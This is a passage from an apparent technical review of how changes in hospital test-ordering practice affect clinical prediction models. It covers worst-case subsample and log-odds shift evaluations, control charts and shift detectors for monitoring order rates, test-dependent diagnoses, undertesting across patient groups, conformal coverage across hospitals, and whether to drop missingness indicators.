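In the 10,000-patient example, the model misclassifies the 200 ill patients who were not tested and the 1,800 well patients who were. A subsample of half the patients must contain 500 ill and 4,500 well patients. The worst such subsample contains all 2,000 misclassified patients and 3,000 whom the model classifies correctly.

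| Share of patients kept | Ill patients tested | Well patients tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Two thirds | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Half | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| A fifth | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A smaller subsample can therefore represent a larger change in practice.

### Estimating the worst case from real data

A researcher can easily find the worst subsample by hand if patients differ only in whether they are ill or well. Few patients are exactly alike once age, sex and other characteristics are included, so the researcher has to estimate the expected errors. Subbaswamy and colleagues do this in four steps.

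1. They split the data into ten parts. For each part, they use the other nine to train a second model, which predicts the first model's error from the order, disease status and demographics.
2. They estimate a cut-off for each kind of patient, such that a share k of those patients have a predicted error above it.
3. The patients above their cut-off form the worst subsample.
4. They average the predicted errors in the subsample, then correct this average by the difference between the actual and predicted errors of the selected patients.

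The last step matters because flexible models tend to smooth out extremes, so an average of their predictions alone could be badly biased. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the corrected estimate approaches the true worst case as quickly as it would if the expected errors and cut-offs were known exactly. The proof also gives confidence intervals, which widen as the subsample shrinks. For very small subsamples, the estimate may still be too optimistic because the second model may smooth over rare patients with large errors.

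The researcher does not need to retrain the model or collect new data, so the method would suit an outside reviewer such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which funded the work. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest that a reviewer could use the results to write a "warning label" describing the ordering practices under which a model is unsafe.

### A check against a second hospital

To test the method, Subbaswamy and colleagues used 278,947 emergency department encounters from Hospital A, and 2.1% of these encounters involved sepsis. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to diagnose sepsis from demographics, vital signs, white blood cell count, lactate, and indicators of whether each of the two laboratory results was missing. They set aside 10,000 patients for the evaluation.

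Hospital B belonged to the same network and had 96,574 encounters. Its patients were similar in age and sex to Hospital A's, and a similar share had no white blood cell count (28%, compared with 27% at Hospital A). The main difference in testing was lactate, which doctors ordered for 11% of patients at Hospital A and 23% at Hospital B.

Using only Hospital A's data, the researchers looked for the subsample size at which 23% of patients in the worst subsample had a test order, and found that it was 39%. They expected the model to be at least as accurate at Hospital B as in that subsample, since Hospital B's practice was unlikely to be worse than the worst case. Accuracy at Hospital B was lower than at Hospital A and roughly equal to the predicted worst case, well within the 95% confidence interval.

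The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one pair of hospitals. The close match is also a little suspicious, because a worst case should normally be worse than the actual result. Part of the loss at Hospital B may have come from its higher rate of sepsis (2.8%), which can lower accuracy on its own. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would have an accuracy of 97.9% at Hospital A and 97.2% at Hospital B.

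The choice of fixed variables may also have affected the prediction. The analysis held only demographics and disease status fixed, but emergency doctors presumably order lactate partly because of a fast pulse or a fever. The worst subsample may therefore have contained too many well patients with abnormal vital signs, as in the temperature example.

### Selective and widespread testing

Doubling the ordering rate reduced the model's accuracy only slightly, and Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the model is safe under a wide range of ordering practices. The risk came from changes in which patients were tested. As the worst-case subsamples got smaller, the correlation between having sepsis and having a test order steadily weakened. The model would therefore do worse at a hospital that tests widely than at one that tests selectively, even if doctors at both recognise sepsis equally well.

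However, accuracy is a poor measure for judging a fall in testing. At Hospital A, missing every case of sepsis would lower a model's accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points, whereas false alarms could lower it far more. A search for the lowest accuracy will therefore tend to find practices that cause false alarms. In the 10,000-patient example, halving the testing rates triples the number of ill patients the model misses, but its accuracy rises from 80% to 85% because it also raises 900 fewer false alarms. The method works with other measures of error, so a reviewer could give each missed case more weight than a false alarm.

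The same caution applies to a comparison with qSOFA, a bedside score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and level of consciousness. Subbaswamy and colleagues found that the model was significantly more accurate than qSOFA in worst-case subsamples of every size. The test was hard for the model in one respect, because the subsamples contained the patients on whom it did worst. But when sepsis is rare, a method can also score higher on accuracy by flagging fewer patients.

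They also evaluated a second random forest, trained to be stable when ordering changes. They tested each model on its own worst-case subsample. The stable model's advantage over the first grew as the subsamples shrank, but the difference was statistically significant only when the subsample contained a tenth of the patients or fewer. Doctors had ordered lactate for about a tenth of the patients without sepsis, so a subsample that small could consist almost entirely of tested patients, which would be an extreme change in practice.

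### Shifting the odds of a test

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, describe the change in ordering directly instead of choosing a subsample size. They use the log-odds of having a test, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of having it to the chance of not having it. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1 and 27% has log-odds of −1.

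Let η(A, Y) be the current log-odds of a test for a patient of age A, where Y is 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one. The new log-odds are

η(A, Y) + δ₀ × (1 − Y) + δ₁ × Y,

so δ₀ changes testing among healthy patients and δ₁ changes it among ill ones. Adding 1 to both would raise testing rates of 27% and 73% to 50% and 88%. The log-odds scale keeps every rate between 0% and 100%. It also makes changes in common and rare tests easier to compare, since an increase of ten percentage points is modest for a test that 60% of patients get but enormous for one that 1 in 10,000 gets.

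Each patient's weight is the density ratio, the probability of that patient's data under the new practice divided by the probability under the old one:

w = exp(s × O) × (1 + exp(η)) / (1 + exp(η + s)),

where s is δ₁ for an ill patient and δ₀ for a healthy one, and O is 1 if the patient had the test and 0 otherwise. For a tested patient, w is the new chance of a test divided by the old chance. For an untested patient, it is the new chance of no test divided by the old one. In the 10,000-patient example, broad testing adds 3.58 to the log-odds for well patients. The formula then gives weights of 4.5 for those tested and 0.125 for those untested, as in the table.

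Finding the worst shift means trying different values of δ₀ and δ₁ within chosen bounds. This is simple with two numbers but hard with dozens, as when many tests can change separately. Large weights also make the estimates noisy, so the search may pick a shift that looks bad only by chance.

Thams and colleagues therefore also approximate the error with a quadratic function of the shift. They calculate its slope and curvature at current practice from how the model's error varies with test orders among similar patients, so they need no weights. In an image classification task with 31 possible shifts, the approximation found a more damaging combination than reweighting in 96 of 100 simulations. Reweighting seems to work better for a single test, though. In a simulation of laboratory ordering, its estimates stayed close to the truth even for large shifts, while the approximation became less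 accurate.

### A simulated fall in testing

Thams and colleagues demonstrate the method with simulated patients, half of whom are ill. Doctors test 27% of the healthy patients and 73% of the ill ones. Test results average −0.5 in healthy patients and 0.5 in ill ones, with a standard deviation of 1, so the two groups' results overlap considerably. The model bases its prediction on the test result if there is one. Otherwise it predicts a risk of 27%, the proportion of untested patients in the training data who are ill.

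The researchers then changed the log-odds of testing by the same amount for every patient. A small increase slightly improved the model's predictions, and a large one made them worse. A decrease did more harm than an increase of the same size. When testing falls, more ill patients go untested, so the model classes them as probably healthy and has no results to correct the mistake. An order becomes a weaker sign of illness when testing rises, but the extra results partly make up for this.

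For example, subtracting 1.05 from the log-odds of testing reduces the overall testing rate from 50% to 30% and accuracy from 75% to 69%. Based on the simulation's settings, adding 1.05 would leave accuracy at about 74%.

At Hospital A, by contrast, the danger was more widespread testing. One likely reason for the difference is that half of the simulated patients are ill, so missed cases affect accuracy as much as false alarms do. The simulated change also applied equally to ill and healthy patients, whereas the worst-case subsamples at Hospital A could combine more testing of healthy patients with less testing of patients with sepsis.

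### Implausible policies and the need for bounds

Thams and colleagues object that a worst-case subsample can imply an absurd ordering policy. In their simulation, any subsample smaller than 27% of the data has the same worst case, in which doctors test every healthy patient and no ill ones. A model that fails under this policy may still be safe in practice.

Choosing a larger subsample excludes absurd policies but can also exclude realistic ones. In the 10,000-patient example, broad testing raises the share of well patients tested from 20% to 90%. A subsample can match that increase only if it contains at most two ninths of the patients. At that size, the worst case is a policy where doctors test 90% of well patients and only 10% of ill patients. Because the subsample size is the only setting, the researcher cannot include the realistic policy without also including the absurd one.

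Log-odds shifts let the researcher rule out implausible policies separately. Thams and colleagues imagine three rounds of discussion with clinicians, using the same simulated patients. The constraint in the second row of the table limits how much the change in testing can differ between ill and healthy patients.

| Allowed changes in testing | Worst policy found | Accuracy (originally 75%) |
|---|---|---|
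| Any change for ill or healthy patients | Every healthy patient tested, no ill ones | 16% |
| Any overall change, but a difference of at most 1 in log-odds between the two groups | Nobody tested | 50% |
| The same change for both groups, with a fall of at most 20 percentage points | Fewer tests for both groups | 69% |

The third policy is plausible, and a hospital might well accept 69%. But the worst-case accuracy rose from 16% to 69% only because the imagined clinicians ruled out more changes, so the result is reliable only if their judgement is. Thams and colleagues acknowledge that if the bounds leave out an important real change, the estimated worst-case accuracy will be too high.

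Past changes could help to set the bounds. Lactate testing rose by 1.0 in log-odds around SEP-1, and Hospitals A and B differ by 0.9. Both figures are close to the 1.05 in the third round, so 1.05 seems a reasonable bound for an overall change in lactate testing. It would not cover adding lactate to an admission order set, which shifted the log-odds for well patients by 3.58 in the 10,000-patient example. It is harder to set a bound on how much the change differs between ill and well patients, and neither of the real figures shows that difference.

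A researcher can also start by deciding what performance would be unacceptable. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) sets a level of error in advance and perturbs the data until the model reaches it. Suppose the hospital in the 10,000-patient example would not accept an accuracy below 70%. In the worst-case subsamples, accuracy could fall to this level if doctors tested 70% of ill patients and 30% of well ones, instead of 80% and 20%. Clinicians may find it easier to judge whether such a change could happen than to set bounds in log-odds.

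### Later applications

Later studies have applied these ideas mainly to related problems. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* (Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues, 2024) used worst-case subsamples to find groups of patients for whom a model works poorly. The study evaluated a model that predicts deterioration on the ward, using 60,998 encounters at five hospitals. The model's AUROC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the worst 5% of patients, many of whom had sepsis or acute respiratory failure. The method allowed the mix of patients to vary but not the ordering of tests, so the study does not show how the model would respond to a new ordering practice.

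*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses eICU, a database of intensive care patients from many US hospitals, to estimate how a model trained at one hospital would perform at others. The model predicts abnormal results for tests such as BNP and troponin, so the outcome is known only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. The study compares several ways of estimating the model's error among all patients, but the real data cannot show which estimate is most accurate because the untested patients have no results.

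A test on old records can miss a serious problem, as happened with the intensive care model BEACON. Its developers suspected that it relied on how often staff took measurements. They resampled the test data to imitate measurements at regular intervals and found only a minor effect. *A global log for medical AI* reports on the model's deployment at the University Hospital of Bern. Among patients who would develop circulatory failure within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the latest lactate measurement was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors could have taken the falling score as a sign that a patient was improving.

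The data may have justified some of that decline, since patients with old results probably looked healthier to their doctors. But BEACON's developers had excluded every time point without a lactate or blood pressure measurement, because they could not tell whether the patient was in circulatory failure then. This removed many of the situations in which laboratory results go out of date, so the earlier test could hardly have detected the problem.

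## Detecting a change in ordering after deployment

A hospital that uses a prediction model can watch for changes in ordering without waiting for outcomes. Orders reach the laboratory system within minutes, but it can take weeks to learn whether a patient died or developed the predicted disease. The simplest thing to monitor is the order rate, the share of patients who get a test in a given week.

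### Control charts for order rates

A control chart plots a rate over time, with limits that chance variation should rarely cross. Suppose a hospital admits 500 patients a week and doctors order lactate for 11% of them, the rate that Subbaswamy and colleagues found at Hospital A. The standard error of the weekly rate is

√(0.11 × 0.89 / 500) = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points.

The chart's limits, set at three standard errors, are 6.8% and 15.2%, or 34 and 76 orders a week. If the rate rose to 23%, as at Hospital B, doctors would order about 115 tests a week, and the chart would almost certainly show the change in the first week.

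Smaller changes take longer to detect. If the rate rose only to 13%, each week would have about an 8% chance of crossing the limit, so the alarm would take about 12 weeks on average. A cumulative sum chart detects small changes faster because it adds up the excess from each week. The hospital could add each week's orders minus 60 to a running total, resetting the total to zero whenever it would become negative. At the old average of 55 orders a week, the total keeps returning to zero. At 65, it grows by about 5 a week and passes an alarm level of 25 after five or six weeks.

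The baseline should come from the model's training data and stay fixed. In the lactate data that Rhee and colleagues collected around SEP-1, testing rose by an average of only 1.4 percentage points a quarter, so a chart that compared each quarter with the one before might never have raised an alarm. Even with a fixed baseline, a typical hospital would probably have had no alarm until SEP-1 took effect, two years into the rise. The study averaged about 60 patients per hospital per quarter, which puts the chart's upper limit at about 74% for a baseline of 55.1%. The average testing rate was 61.9% before SEP-1 and 77.9% afterwards.

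Charts for individual wards and patient groups can reveal changes that don't stand out on a hospital-wide chart. If one ward with 50 of the 500 weekly admissions raised its lactate rate from 11% to 50%, the hospital's overall rate would rise only to 14.9%, just under the limit. The ward's own upper limit would be 24.3%, so its chart would show the change at once. But each extra chart adds false alarms. With 200 charts, chance alone would cause roughly one every two weeks. Holidays and epidemics also make weekly rates vary more than the formula allows for, so a hospital may need to set wider limits based on its own past variation.

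### Abnormal results and time between tests

The order rate can stay the same even when the reasons for ordering change completely. The table shows the earlier example of 10,000 patients whose doctors act on unrecorded signs, and adds a case in which some wards start testing everyone and the others stop testing, so that doctors test 26% of both ill and well patients.

| | Original practice | Broad testing | Half as much testing | Testing by ward |
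|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order rate | 26% | 90.5% | 13% | 26% |
| High results among tested patients | 28.5% | 16.3% | 28.5% | 16.0% |
| AUROC of the order | 0.80 | 0.525 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Testing by ward makes the order useless as a sign of illness. The hospital's order rate stays the same, but the share of high results falls from 28.5% to 16.0%, which would reveal the change. When doctors order half as many tests, the order rate falls and the share of high results stays the same. A hospital therefore needs to track both measures.

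A change in ordering can also appear in the timing of tests. A rule that requires a repeat lactate shortens the time between tests and adds results for each patient, even if doctors test the same people as before. Tracking the time from admission to the test would show whether doctors are using procalcitonin later in the stay, as the 2026 sepsis guidelines suggest.

### Separating changed ordering from changed patients

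During a flu epidemic, doctors order more tests because more patients have a fever, even though their ordering practice is the same. To tell this apart from a real change in practice, a hospital can fit a model of which patients were tested in the past. The model estimates each new patient's chance of being tested under the old practice, using only information that staff recorded before the order, such as age, temperature and reason for admission. The hospital adds up these chances to get the expected number of orders and compares it with the actual number. Parikh and colleagues used this approach in their cancer clinics.

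Suppose the hospital that uses temperature to decide whom to test admits 500 patients a week, and its doctors test 80% of patients with a fever and 10% of the others.

| Week | Patients with a fever | Expected orders | Observed orders | Observed / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 80 + 40 = 120 | 118 | 0.98 |
| Flu epidemic | 200 | 160 + 30 = 190 | 194 | 1.02 |
| New order set | 100 | 80 + 40 = 120 | 190 | 1.58 |

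A control chart would raise an alarm both during the epidemic and in the week the order set changed, because orders exceed its upper limit of 149 in both periods. The ratio of observed to expected orders differs clearly from 1 only when the order set changes.

This comparison can account only for differences that staff record. If more patients arrive with mottled skin and nobody writes it down, the extra orders will look like a change in practice. The result also depends on recording practices staying the same. If nurses start taking temperatures more often, they will find more fevers and the expected number of orders will rise.

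Matching is a simpler alternative. A hospital could match patients from before and after a certain date, as Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) matched Black and White emergency patients in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*. At a Boston hospital, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a complete blood count, a gap of 9.1 percentage points. The gap shrank to 1.7 points when the researchers paired patients of the same age and sex with the same complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency). For troponin, matching reversed the gap, and Black patients were 2.1 points more likely to have the test than matched White patients.

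Matching discards patients who have no counterpart. In Boston, the matched group included 51.0% of Black patients' visits and 19.3% of White patients' visits. Because nurses might score Black and White patients differently, the researchers repeated the analysis without the triage score and found similar results. A comparison over time would need the same check if triage practice had changed.

### How general shift detectors work

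A general shift detector compares two sets of records, such as the training data and data from the last two weeks, without anyone having to specify in advance what might have changed. Most use a two-sample test, which measures the difference between the sets and estimates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large. For a yes/no input, such as whether a test was ordered, a chi-squared test compares the two rates. For a numeric input, such as lactate, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which give the share of patients at or below each value.

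Statistical tests that check one input at a time miss changes in the relationship between inputs. If doctors stopped testing patients with a fever and tested the same number of patients without one, neither the order rate nor the distribution of temperatures would change. A statistical test that uses only recorded results can also miss a drop in ordering. In the example with half as much testing, the recorded results have the same distribution as before, even though the model misses three times as many ill patients.

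Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare all the inputs together. It uses a function k that measures how similar two patients are:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 × E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are random patients from the source, y and y′ are random patients from the target, and E is the average over all such pairs. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / (2σ²)), where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the two patients' data. This k equals 1 for patients with identical data and approaches 0 for patients with very different data. If the source and target have the same distribution, the terms cancel and MMD is zero. To judge whether a larger value could be due to chance, the researcher can shuffle patients between the two sets many times and recalculate MMD each time.

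With many inputs, MMD can miss a change in one of them, because a single test contributes little to the distance between patients. The choice of σ also matters, because almost no two patients count as similar if it is too small, and almost all do if it is too large. Reducing the number of inputs before computing MMD helps, but can discard the change. Fernández-Narro and colleagues compressed their data into three dimensions that kept only 15% of the variation, although they checked the result with a second compression method.

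Another option is to compare the model's predictions instead of its inputs, as Subasri and colleagues did with the Toronto detector.

1. They trained the mortality model on source data.
2. They ran it on held-out source patients and on patients from the target, and kept only the predictions.
3. They tested the difference between the two sets of predictions with MMD.
4. They repeated the test with larger samples of target patients, to see how many were necessary to detect the shift.
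5. To follow changes over time, they moved a 14-day window forward one day at a time.

Such a detector can miss serious changes in ordering, as well as changes in inputs that the model hardly uses. In the 10,000-patient example, the model makes only two predictions, 31% and 2.7%. With σ set to 0.2, their similarity is 0.37, and the formula reduces to 1.26 times the square of the change in the order rate. MMD² is 0.52 for broad testing and 0.02 for half as much testing. Testing by ward makes the predictions useless, but MMD² is exactly zero because the model gives each prediction to the same number of patients as before.

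Subasri and colleagues chose this combination after comparing several on artificial shifts, made by adding noise to inputs or swapping them. They did not simulate missing tests, so another detector might be better at finding changes in ordering. Their detector still flagged the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing. It found no shift for the pandemic as a whole but found one in April 2020, during the first wave, so a long comparison period can hide a short disruption.

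### When a detected shift is harmless

A detector can correctly report a shift that does no harm. When the hospital that decides whom to test by temperature switches to broad testing, a detector that compares inputs will raise an alarm, but a model that receives the temperature will still predict correctly. Predictions can also shift for a good reason, such as the arrival of sicker patients.

Statistical significance is weak evidence of harm, because with enough data even trivial changes are significant. In 100,000 admissions, an order rate of 11.5% is five standard errors above a baseline of 11%.

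Some evidence links detected shifts to changes in model performance. Fernández-Narro and colleagues grouped years by how similar their data were, and separately by how well models trained in one year performed in the others. The two groupings were significantly associated, but both mainly reflected the switch to new disease codes, so the result does not show that shifts usually predict a loss of accuracy.

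The ratio of observed to expected orders can help show whether a change in ordering caused an alarm. If it did, the hospital can estimate the effect on the model's error by reweighting its old records to match the new testing rates.

### Diagnoses that depend on a test

Monitoring a model's accuracy to find harm can mislead when a diagnosis is recorded only if someone did a test. For example, doctors usually identify acute kidney injury from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood. The creatinine criteria in KDIGO, a common guideline, require a rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to at least 1.5 times the baseline within seven days, so a patient with fewer than two tests cannot meet them.

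Oliveira, Duarte-Ramos and colleagues (2024) studied this at a Portuguese hospital in *Effects of inpatient creatinine testing frequency on acute kidney injury identification*. Of 33,539 adult stays, 13,061 had no creatinine test. They analysed 17,269 of the others, leaving out patients whose creatinine was already high on admission. Of these, 9.1% had a kidney injury under the KDIGO criteria and 7.0% under the older AKIN criteria, which require any rise in creatinine to occur within 48 hours. Nearly half of the stays long enough to have a gap of more than 48 hours between tests had one. When they ignored the time limits, 11.2% had a large enough rise in creatinine. Some of these extra cases may have developed too slowly to count as acute, but others were probably injuries that more frequent testing would have confirmed.

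Diagnosis codes add another step, because a doctor must notice the test result before anyone can code the acute kidney injury. *Epidemiology of AKI* reports that creatinine criteria identify about ten times as many cases as codes do.

The amount of testing can also change over time. *Acute kidney injury in the UK* reports that the share of adults in Grampian, Scotland, who had no kidney blood test during the year fell from 71.2% in 2003 to 62.6% in 2012. Testing a larger share of adults could by itself have increased the number of kidney injuries recorded.

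A change in test ordering can have a large effect on a model's measured accuracy. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a kidney injury, and doctors order enough creatinine tests to detect 60 of them. The hospital counts the other 40 as healthy. A model that uses neither creatinine results nor creatinine orders flags 150 patients: 54 of the 60 detected cases, 12 of the 40 undetected cases and 84 patients without an injury. The hospital then starts testing everyone daily, while the patients and the model's predictions stay the same.

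| | Selective testing | Daily testing of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded kidney injuries | 60 (6%) | 100 (10%) |
| Recorded cases that the model flags | 54 | 66 |
| Measured sensitivity | 90% | 66% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 36% | 44% |

The model's sensitivity was 66% all along, but kidney injury now appears to be two thirds more common and the model appears to miss far more cases than before. If the hospital later went back to selective testing, measured sensitivity would rise to 90% again, which might look like an improvement.

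Alarms can have a similar effect if doctors respond by testing the flagged patients more. *Risk Factors and Prediction of Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Urology Patients* (2026) warns that more frequent testing of patients doctors considered high-risk may have inflated its count of injuries. If a model's alarms prompt extra tests, those tests could find more cases among the patients it flags, which would raise its positive predictive value even if its predictions were no better.

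The same problem affects counts of infections. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, which counts cases of sepsis due to COVID-19, notes that its estimates depend on hospitals' virus testing policies. Coding habits can also change the recorded rate of a disease when testing stays the same. The *Hospital Toolkit for Adult Sepsis Surveillance* from CDC, the US public health agency, reports that diagnosis codes showed sepsis increasing between 2009 and 2014, while a definition based on clinical data showed a stable rate.

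Hospitals can check a model's measured accuracy by testing a random sample of the patients whose doctors did not order the test. For creatinine, the laboratory could sometimes use blood left over from other tests. Hospitals can also track an outcome that does not depend on the test, such as death, although a model built to predict kidney injury may predict death poorly.

### Unequal testing between patient groups

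If doctors test one group of patients less than another, more of that group's cases go unrecorded. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) examined what happens when developers train a model on such data and label every untested patient as healthy. They distinguished a difference in overall testing rates, which may reflect different needs, from undertesting, in which doctors are less likely to test one group than another at the same level of risk.

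Their analysis found that undertesting does not always make a model rank patients less well in one group than in the other. If the two groups have the same characteristics, and those characteristics relate to the disease in the same way, the model performs equally well in both. In simulations where one group was at higher risk, the gap in AUROC grew as doctors missed more cases in that group. When doctors instead missed cases in the lower-risk group, the gap stayed at 0.01 or less, because that group had few cases to miss.

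A gap can also appear when the same symptoms imply different risks in the two groups, as with heart attacks in women and men. If doctors judge both groups by the same symptoms, they may miss even high-risk patients in one group, and the model learns to rank those patients too low.

These results concern ranking, so they do not rule out other harms. A model could rank patients correctly within each group and still underestimate every risk in the undertested group. The simulations also assumed that patients' characteristics fully determine whether they have the disease, which is never true in practice.

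In MIMIC-IV, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens found lower testing rates among Black patients for several tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and BNP. A later matched comparison suggests that much of the difference in blood count testing came from age, complaint and urgency, so the lower rates alone do not prove undertesting. The differences that remained after matching were about two percentage points or less.

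Even a small difference between groups could grow if doctors act on the model's predictions. If the model underestimates risk in one group, doctors may test that group less, which leaves more cases unrecorded and makes the low estimates look correct. Monitoring accuracy would not reveal this, but comparing observed with expected orders in each group might. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) proposes a training method that estimates the missing labels instead of treating untested patients as healthy.

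### Coverage across hospitals

Some models give a set of possible outcomes instead of a single risk, and hospitals can monitor how often the set contains the true outcome. Conformal prediction builds such sets using patients with known outcomes. The developer calculates each patient's error, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. For 90% coverage, the developer chooses the limit that about 90% of these errors do not exceed. A new patient's set contains every outcome whose error would be within the limit. If the limit is 0.3 and the predicted risk of death is 4%, the set contains only survival.

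The 90% is an average over all patients, and coverage can be much lower in some groups. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and Shi, ICML 2026) reports 90% coverage overall in a dataset of intensive care patients from many hospitals, but only 82% in a subgroup with few missing values. Patients with many measurements may well have been sicker, and their outcomes harder to predict. If that subgroup made up a fifth of all patients, 92% coverage among the others would bring the average to 90%.

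To correct this, they set separate error limits for patients with and without a particular measurement, choosing the one whose availability varies most between hospitals. This roughly halved the largest gap between a subgroup's coverage and the 90% target. In *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, Fan, Park and colleagues (2026) aim for valid coverage for every pattern of missing values rather than just two groups.

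In a fuller version of the ICML paper, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested the method on 106,488 patients from 82 hospitals and found a less consistent benefit. The table shows, in percentage points, how much closer the worse-covered group came to 90% coverage than it did with a single limit for everyone.

| Model | Patients from all test hospitals together | Average within hospitals |
|---|---|---|
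| Logistic regression | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| Neural network | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.3 | −0.2 |

Neither figure for the boosted trees was statistically significant. The gains for the other two models shrank mainly because errors at different hospitals cancel out in the combined data. If coverage is 85% at one hospital and 95% at another of the same size, the combined figure is 90%. Monitoring across a hospital network should therefore include coverage at each hospital.

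Separate limits remain valid when more patients have the measurement, as long as the patients who have it resemble those who had it before. When doctors extend a test to healthier patients, the errors among tested patients change, and the old limit no longer guarantees 90%.

Overall coverage can also be high when coverage is poor for the outcome that matters most. With the boosted trees and separate limits, the sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of patients, but for only 16.1% of those who died. Most patients survived, so the method could reach its target while missing most deaths. Setting limits by both predicted risk and outcome raised coverage of deaths to 90.8%, but 63.7% of patients then received a set containing both death and survival, which doesn't help a doctor distinguish between the two.

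In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a related danger in systems that use conformal prediction to decide which cases need human review. If the outcome becomes more or less common, overall coverage and the share of cases sent for review may not show how many patients with the outcome the system releases without review.

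## Whether to leave ordering information out

If a hospital might not notice a change in test ordering, a developer could leave ordering information out of the model from the start. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Ordering practice differs between hospitals and changes over time.
2. A model that uses ordering information becomes less accurate when the practice changes.
3. The hospital may not notice the loss.
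4. Developers should therefore remove missingness indicators, test counts and similar inputs.

Gao and colleagues support the claim about accuracy with a 2020 note by van Smeden, Groenwold and Moons on missingness indicators. An indicator stays reliable only if values are missing for the same reasons in training and in use. For example, if nurses start ticking a box for every routine check because the ticks count towards their performance review, a missing tick is no longer a sign that the patient was well. Groenwold warned that introducing a model can itself cause such a change.

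SEP-1 and the shortage of blood culture bottles are strong evidence that ordering practice changes, but removing ordering information from a model may not solve the problem this creates.

### What remains after deleting an indicator

In the example of 10,000 patients whose doctors act on unrecorded signs, the developer could delete the missingness indicator and enter a normal lactate for everyone without a test. The model would then make only two predictions, 75.7% for patients with a high lactate and 4.8% for everyone else.

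If the hospital then starts testing almost everyone, the true risk with a high lactate falls to 45%, but the model still predicts 75.7%. Deleting the indicator has not improved this prediction, because the model learned it from patients whose doctors were already worried, and that worry influenced who had their lactate measured.

Deleting the indicator does help the man with the hernia. With a normal result, his estimated risk is 4.8%, closer to his true risk of 3.8% than the 12.9% a model with the indicator would give.

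A real model may benefit less from leaving out ordering information, because imputed values can reveal which patients had no test. In the Boston intensive care data, Jeanselme and colleagues found that ignoring ordering did not improve transportability between weekdays and weekends.

### What exclusion costs

Leaving out ordering information often makes predictions worse while ordering practice is stable. In the Leuven study of bloodstream infections, Gao and colleagues updated each patient's risk daily from 21 inputs, and 3.1% of the catheter episodes ended in an infection. Adding indicators of which values were missing generally improved every imputation method and made the methods perform more alike. No combination did much better than using the indicators and filling in a fixed value for each missing one, which also took the least computing time.

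In Leuven, the best method without indicators had an AUROC only 0.006 lower. The difference was 0.018 in the South Korean experiment that added a yes/no input for laboratory orders to vital signs. Gao and colleagues still recommend considering indicators. They suggest updating the model as practice changes, but only after working out what has changed.

Ordering information does not always need to be left out, because some changes in ordering are harmless. At the hospital that decides by temperature alone, an order adds no information if the model already has the patient's temperature, so leaving it out neither reduces accuracy nor protects against anything. When doctors act on signs that nobody records, orders improve predictions the most, but they also do the most damage when ordering changes. Leaving orders out therefore tends to give the most protection where it also reduces accuracy the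 most.

A hospital that monitors only AUROC can miss a loss, because AUROC can remain stable. A chart of order rates and abnormal results would often show the change in ordering within weeks. A hospital that believes its model contains no ordering information might not keep such a chart, but the prediction of 75.7% shows that it would still need one.

### Handling missing values from development to use

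A developer who removes the indicators must still decide how the model should handle an untested patient. Tsvetanova and colleagues studied how this decision should affect the earlier stages of a model's development. They simulated 600 scenarios, each with 100,000 patients for training and 100,000 for testing. One of the two inputs was missing for 10%, 20% or 50% of patients. The reasons for missing values could differ between training and testing.

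For models that accept patients with missing values, the safest choice was to handle those values the same way in training, testing and practice. For models that require every value, developers should train and test on complete data or use multiple imputation that includes the outcome. A mismatch in how missing values were handled across stages mainly distorted calibration. Errors in estimated performance depended more on how researchers filled in missing values in the test data than on how they trained the model.

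Mismatches occur in widely used models. According to Tsvetanova and colleagues, the developers of QRISK, a British score for cardiovascular disease, included the outcome when they used multiple imputation, but in practice the score replaces missing values with averages. The researchers also compared methods of filling in missing values in 6,600 patients who had lung surgery, 204 of whom died within 90 days. Regression and multiple imputation gave similar estimates of performance in these patients, while other mismatches could produce quite large errors.

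Consistency does not protect a model from every change in ordering. When missingness depended on both the missing value and the outcome, every imputation method worsened a model's predictions for patients with complete data, especially their calibration. Refitting the imputation in the new data reduced but did not eliminate the errors in estimated performance. Tsvetanova and colleagues did not test missingness indicators, but they cite earlier work suggesting that indicators may give partial protection in such cases. The argument for exclusion implies the opposite, although the protection presumably depends on the reasons for missing values staying the same.

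Requiring a lactate result before any prediction would remove the information in the order, since every patient would be tested. But the hospital would have to give the test to patients who do not otherwise need it, and the developer would have to estimate what those patients' results look like.

### Repeating what the clinician already suspects

Another argument for leaving out ordering information applies even if ordering practice never changes. A doctor who orders a lactate test because she suspects sepsis learns little from a model that raises its estimate of sepsis risk because she ordered the test.

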